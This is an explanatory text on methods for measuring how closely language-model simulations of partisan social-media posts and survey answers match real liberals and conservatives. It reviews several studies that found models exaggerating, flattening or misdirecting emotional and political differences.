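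To decide whether the model is further from conservatives than liberals are, the researcher should resample the conservative authors once per repetition, use that sample to calculate both distances, and record the difference. An interval for that difference is more reliable than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because both distances depend on the same conservatives. To claim that the model matches conservatives, the researcher should choose a limit in advance, such as half the partisan baseline, and show that the whole interval for the model's distance is below it. If the baseline is no higher than the noise floor, the researcher can't tell the two parties apart on that topic and needs more authors before using the baseline to judge any model.

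## Reading the gap: exaggeration, flattening or the wrong direction

Once a gap is clearly larger than noise, researchers need to know what kind of gap it is. A distance can't tell them, because it has no sign. Here are two invented models that have both been told to write as conservatives:

| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism | Mean absolute difference from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
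| Real conservatives | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Model that exaggerates | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.075 |
| Model that ignores the prompt | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.075 |

The model in the last row matches the real liberals in the running example. The exaggerating model is twice as far from those liberals as real conservatives are. Both models get the same score, but a developer would have to adjust them in opposite directions to fix them.

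### Signed differences and the total

The simplest remedy is to subtract the human prevalence of each label from the model's and keep the sign. For the steered model in the running example, this gives −25 points for anger, −20 for disgust, −10 for fear and +35 for optimism, a pattern similar to the excess cheerfulness that He and colleagues found.

Averaging signed differences brings back the problem, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Chapala and colleagues show this with survey answers. For each question, they marked the answer that people feel social pressure to give, such as more government help with health insurance. They then measured how far the model's answers leaned towards it compared with people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over nine questions, the results were:

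| | Signed gap | Gap ignoring the sign | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.224 | 0.314 | 0.172 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.117 | 0.178 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.078 |

The larger Llama has the smallest signed gap, partly because it chose the approved answer too often on racial diversity and too rarely on gay marriage, and these errors offset each other. Its absolute gap is nearly the same as GPT-4.1-mini's, but its divergence is almost twice as high. Where people chose moderate options, it tended to split its answers between the extremes, which barely changes the average.

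The next thing to check is the total number of labels per text. The split into mix and total already showed that most of the steered model's gap comes from the mix of emotions, but in other cases the total matters more. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* compares posts by 537 simulated Americans and Canadians with the reactions that Facebook users left on links about the end of Roe v. Wade. Left-leaning Facebook users clicked "Angry" more and "Haha" less than right-leaning ones, though according to the paper this trade-off may partly come from normalising. The right-leaning agents mainly expressed less emotion of every kind rather than replacing anger with laughter, a pattern that a comparison of shares could easily miss.

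### The spread within each party

Two groups can have the same prevalence of anger and still be made up of very different people. Suppose half of all conservative posts are angry because half of the authors are angry in 90% of their posts and the other half in 10%. A model that gives every simulated author a 50% chance of anger in each post matches that prevalence. But the standard deviation of authors' anger rates is 40 percentage points among the real conservatives and zero among the simulated ones.

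Measuring this requires several posts from each real and simulated author, and the same number from each author. With ten posts per author, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points between identical authors.

Simulated people often give less varied answers than real people do. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models in place of the participants. The models usually reproduced the main effect, such as ordering more stock under one payment scheme than another. But the spread of their answers was often wrong, and they missed the unusual answers some people gave. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings helped, so a narrow spread sometimes results from the set-up.

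A model can also exaggerate the difference between parties while flattening the differences within them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found both faults in three recent models that answered political surveys as Americans with given demographic traits. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. In one survey, the standard deviation within each party was about 60% of the human figure for Gemma 4 and less than half of it for GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all of each simulated person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

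The researchers then rescaled the answers within each party, which removed the excess party gap by construction. The correlations between answers were still quite inaccurate, an error that comparing only party averages would have missed.

### Position on the line between the parties

The last step is to ask whether the model's error has anything to do with party. Treat each group's prevalences as a point with one coordinate per label, and draw a straight line through the real liberals, at 0, and the real conservatives, at 1. The model's position is the point on that line closest to it. If l, c and m are a label's prevalences among liberals, conservatives and the model's posts, then, summing over labels:

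position = Σ (m − l)(c − l) / Σ (c − l)²

For the steered model:

| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives minus liberals (c − l) | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 | |
| Model minus liberals (m − l) | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | |
| Product of the two | −0.0100 | −0.0100 | 0.0075 | −0.0250 | −0.0375 |
| Square of (c − l) | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |

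The position is −0.0375 / 0.0250 = −1.5. The model was told to write as a conservative, but its text falls beyond the liberals' by 1.5 times the distance between the parties.

Other values have these meanings:

| Position | Model told to write as a conservative | Model told to write as a liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Exaggerates the party difference | Wrong direction, beyond the conservatives |
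| Between 0 and 1 | Flattens the party difference | Flattens the party difference |
| Below 0 | Wrong direction, beyond the liberals | Exaggerates the party difference |

The position describes only the part of the gap that lies along the line. The point at −1.5 has 37.5% anger, 15% disgust, 32.5% fear and 35% optimism. The model differs from it by −12.5, +5, −22.5 and +10 points. The Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.28. Liberals and conservatives are 0.16 apart, so the model is about 1.8 times that distance from the line. Its distance from conservatives is 0.48. About two-thirds of the square of that distance lies along the line and one-third off it.

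The part off the line is mostly fear. Real liberals express more fear than real conservatives, so posts from a model that was simply too liberal would often express it. Only 10% of this model's posts do, so "too cheerful" describes them better than "too liberal". Similarly, a set of posts about pets with 5% anger, 5% disgust, 5% fear and 50% optimism would score −2.6 despite having no political content.

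Chapala and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because the socially approved answer was also the more left-wing one on every question they scored. They suggest looking at questions that hardly divide left from right, where an excess of approved answers is more likely to be politeness. For posts, a similar check would use labels that are equally common in both parties' writing. If the model is far off on those too, party is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

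A model can also have a position of 1 without matching real posts. For example, a model with 30% anger, 50% disgust, 20% fear and 10% optimism has a position of exactly 1, but its posts are angry far less often than real conservatives' posts.

Calculating the position for both partisan prompts helps because one position alone can't show whether the model exaggerates the party difference. Suppose that the same model, told to write as a liberal, produces 15% anger, 10% disgust, 15% fear and 65% optimism. Its position is then −3. This puts its liberals and conservatives 1.5 apart, compared with 1 for real ones, so the model exaggerates the party difference even though its text for both groups is too cheerful.

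Errors in the human data can also look like the faults the position is meant to detect. If a fifth of the authors in each human corpus belong in the other, the measured gap between the parties is too small, and a perfect imitation of conservatives scores 1.33 and looks exaggerated. Small samples inflate the gap instead. With 100 posts from each party, a perfect imitation scores about 0.8 on average. On topics where the parties hardly differ, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the position is meaningless.

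An earlier paper, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), also placed simulated text between two reference points. It defined a caricature as text that is recognisably different from a model's default and that exaggerates the traits of the imagined author at the expense of the topic. On its scale, 0 is the model's text about the topic with no author specified, and 1 is its text in the author's voice with no topic specified. GPT-4's political personas were among the most prone to caricature. Both reference points come from the model, so the method needs no human data but can't show whether real conservatives write like the simulated ones.

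### Caricatures of real users

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* provides the clearest evidence of exaggeration in political posts. The researchers chose 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X and had written at least 50 earlier tweets. Six models, one large and one small from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, then replied to the same tweets these people had replied to.

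With minimal context, the model received only a score for the person's politics, from −1 (Harris or Biden supporter) to 1 (Trump supporter). With rich context, it instead received the person's username, profile and 30 past tweets. A classifier labelled all real and generated replies as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

Rich context made the replies fit each person's side better, but it also made them much more partisan. When DeepSeek's large model replied as Republicans, the fraction of pro-Republican replies rose from about 45% to 95%. When it replied as neutral users, the fraction of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The paper's counts for the three large models show the overall effect:

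| | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, minimal context | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, rich context | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Mistral, minimal context | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Mistral, rich context | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemini, minimal context | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini, rich context | 42% | 36% | 22% |

With minimal context, the overall mix of DeepSeek's replies was close to the real one, with a total variation distance of only 0.06, but the wrong simulated people were producing it. When DeepSeek replied as Republicans, it took the Republican side less consistently than those people did in their own replies. With rich context, the distance rose to 0.43.

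The models also exaggerated style. With rich context, 66% of DeepSeek's pro-Democratic replies contained an emoji and 71% a hashtag, compared with 13% and 4% of real ones. About 5% of real replies were toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The models were rarely toxic with minimal context, but with rich context Google's models exceeded the human rate. For most models, the typical reply was more toxic than most of the 30 tweets in its prompt.

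The researchers conclude that the models exaggerate both left- and right-leaning users, but right-leaning ones more. For instance, the models overused partisan hashtags slightly more in Republican replies. The counts above show a different asymmetry, since nearly all the extra partisan replies from DeepSeek and Mistral were pro-Democratic. These findings are compatible because a model can exaggerate the Republicans it portrays and still portray most undecided people as Democrats.

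The classifier labeled any tweet "neutral" if it did not openly support a party or candidate, so some neutral users were probably partisans who seldom said so. A model that correctly inferred these users' politics from their profiles would still be exaggerating if it stated those politics in every reply.

### How the description of a person drives polarisation

The same paper attributes the exaggeration to how models are trained, not to the prompts. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, give a reason to think prompts matter more than that. They turned Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey into descriptions such as "You are a strong Democrat", and used these to create agents for a simulated social network. They then removed, one after another, the statements about whom the person loves and hates, which party they belong to, and how they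 voted, but kept those about ideology, demographics, interests and most important issues.

The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, and three other models behaved similarly:

| Statements in the description | Gap in warmth towards own and opposing party | Good and bad traits assigned to each party |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 points wider than in the survey | Own party almost all good, opponents almost all bad |
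| Without loves and hates | About the same as in the survey | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided |
| Also without past vote | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided |

The agents exaggerated or flattened the party difference depending on whether their descriptions included a few sentences giving their party, loves and hates. Part of the effect on their warmth ratings is close to automatic, because the researchers derived the loves and hates from the same kind of ratings. The effect on whom they followed is more surprising. With full descriptions, agents followed almost nobody from the other party. Without those sentences, they followed opponents at rates closer to those on real Twitter. Removing the sentences only from the public profiles that other agents saw made little difference.

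Michailidis and colleagues suspect salience is the cause. Surveys ask people for positions even on matters they never think about, and a prompt then turns each answer into a standing instruction. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the descriptions did not make the generated text less political.

No version of the description matched people on every measure. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46% of Democratic agents and 22% of Republican ones said they would follow an opponent. In a study of real Twitter users, 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed someone from the other side. But these agents' feelings about the parties were milder than real people's. Adjusting the prompt until one measure matches could easily make another worse. The agent study did not label emotions in posts, so its figures can't be applied to posts, but a test of partisan posts should vary the description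 of the author in the same way.

### Sharper positions in a milder tone

Model-written text can err in opposite directions on stance and emotion. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's politics by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices".

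After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors became more liberal and those by conservative-leaning authors more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most comments are near zero, so even this small shift was enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% of its side. Toxicity and hostility fell slightly, while anger, fear, sadness and surprise hardly changed.

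The researchers think people used ChatGPT to write replies, and that these replies tended to agree with the post they answered. Comments that a detector rated as probably machine-assisted did lean towards the politics of the post above them. Since most people on the forum reply to their own side, such agreement would sharpen the division overall while keeping the tone polite.

This is indirect evidence about model-written text, because nobody knows which comments had help from a model. The researchers treated the 30% that looked least human as assisted, but they chose that cut-off for convenience, not as an estimate of how many were. Most of the polarisation came from infrequent commenters, whose comments also became longer. Longer comments have more room for phrases from Congress, so part of the shift may come from length. Toxicity also fell in comments that looked human. The researchers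 attribute this to changing norms, but it could have other causes.

If a model takes more extreme positions than real partisans but uses calmer language, it has two faults, and a score that combines stance and emotion would not separate them. If models echo the post they answer, the result of a reply test will also depend on which posts the researcher picked. Reporting results separately for replies to allies and replies to opponents would show this.

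The simulated Americans and Canadians reacting to Roe v. Wade expressed too little anger, but the emotional difference between left and right was slightly too large, and the older and very conservative agents were too alike. More detailed prompts lowered the average anger score further, from 0.23 with demographics alone to 0.10 with the full psychological profile, while fear and sadness rose several-fold.

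### Emotions among agents left to themselves

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million posts from Chirper.ai, a social network where all 32,000 users are language-model agents. Each agent normally starts with a short backstory and then decides for itself what to post. Among the posts with political keywords, the researchers identified 42,627 as liberal and 16,548 as conservative.

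The conservative posts had more anger, disgust and fear, while the liberal posts had more optimism and joy. The conservative posts were also the most toxic, scoring about half a standard deviation above the liberal ones.

We can't tell whether this is a caricature, because the study has no human posts to compare the emotions with. In the abortion tweets that Rao, Chang and colleagues studied, real conservatives were somewhat angrier than liberals, so the difference in anger may be in the right direction but the wrong size. The labelling may also have contributed, because GPT-4o mini decided which posts were conservative. If it treats an angry tone as a sign of conservatism, the posts it labels conservative will be angrier as a result. Placing both groups on a scale from real liberals to real conservatives would show how much of the difference is exaggeration.

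### What a small distance does not prove

A model with a tiny distance and a position of 1 may still write posts that no person would write. Frequencies describe a whole corpus, so a model could match the anger of real conservatives by writing "I am furious" in half its tweets.

A small distance also doesn't show that the emotion has the right target. In one exchange from *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, someone on X scolds people who refuse to vote for Biden. The real reply tells the poster to think again before voting for Biden. Google's small model, imitating the person who replied, wrote, "Exactly! They're letting the radical left destroy everything we hold dear." The model's reply has the expected anger and right-wing stance, so a classifier would probably label it correctly. But it agrees with a Biden supporter while attacking the left.

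Comparing stance and emotion separately can't show whether model-written text attributes an emotion to the wrong side. Two corpora can have the same share of each stance and each emotion even if a tax's opponents are the angry ones in the first and its supporters are in the second. Researchers can label the target of each emotion, or at least compare emotions within each stance.

An overall match can also hide errors about individuals. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) warns that a simulated network can look realistic as a whole but still give people the wrong political contacts. Some of the models it tested separated Democrats from Republicans too sharply, while others mainly gave everyone too few Republican contacts.

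Finally, a match on past events may not hold for new ones, because the model's training data may include the real reactions to Roe v. Wade, for example. Gerard and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by suppressing their models' knowledge of an event. A more direct test is to use an event that happened after training ended, generate the posts before looking at people's reactions, and then compare the two.

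### Whether a close match is desirable

Someone who simulates a forum to test moderation rules needs realistic hostility, because rules that work on polite agents may fail on real users. Chapala and colleagues make a similar case for surveys. Developers train models not to express stereotypes, which is sensible for a chatbot, but a simulation of public opinion is inaccurate if it leaves out views that many people hold. The researchers tried to recover those views by asking models what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, with some success on two of the three models.

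One argument against aiming for a close match is that a model that perfectly imitates angry partisans is also a good tool for flooding a site with fake ones. Hashemi and Macy treat toxic posting by agents as a harm to reduce. They asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again, and agents told to consider the possible harm first were 43% less willing. This result covers only what the agents said they would do, but if the instruction worked in practice, it would deliberately make their posts less like human ones. Ordinary users may not want a match either. Someone who asks for help with a conservative argument about taxes probably wants a good argument rather than one that matches the average emotional tone of conservatives on X.

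So the same missing anger can be an error in a simulator and a reasonable choice in a writing assistant. Treating the parties differently is harder to defend. A model that makes liberals sound like calm optimists and reduces conservatives to slogans and hashtags misrepresents one side in both uses. Cheng and colleagues add that even a flattering caricature does harm, because it makes a varied group look uniform. Developers who want a milder tone can check for unequal treatment by comparing the signed differences under the liberal and conservative prompts, which should show about the same shift toward mildness.
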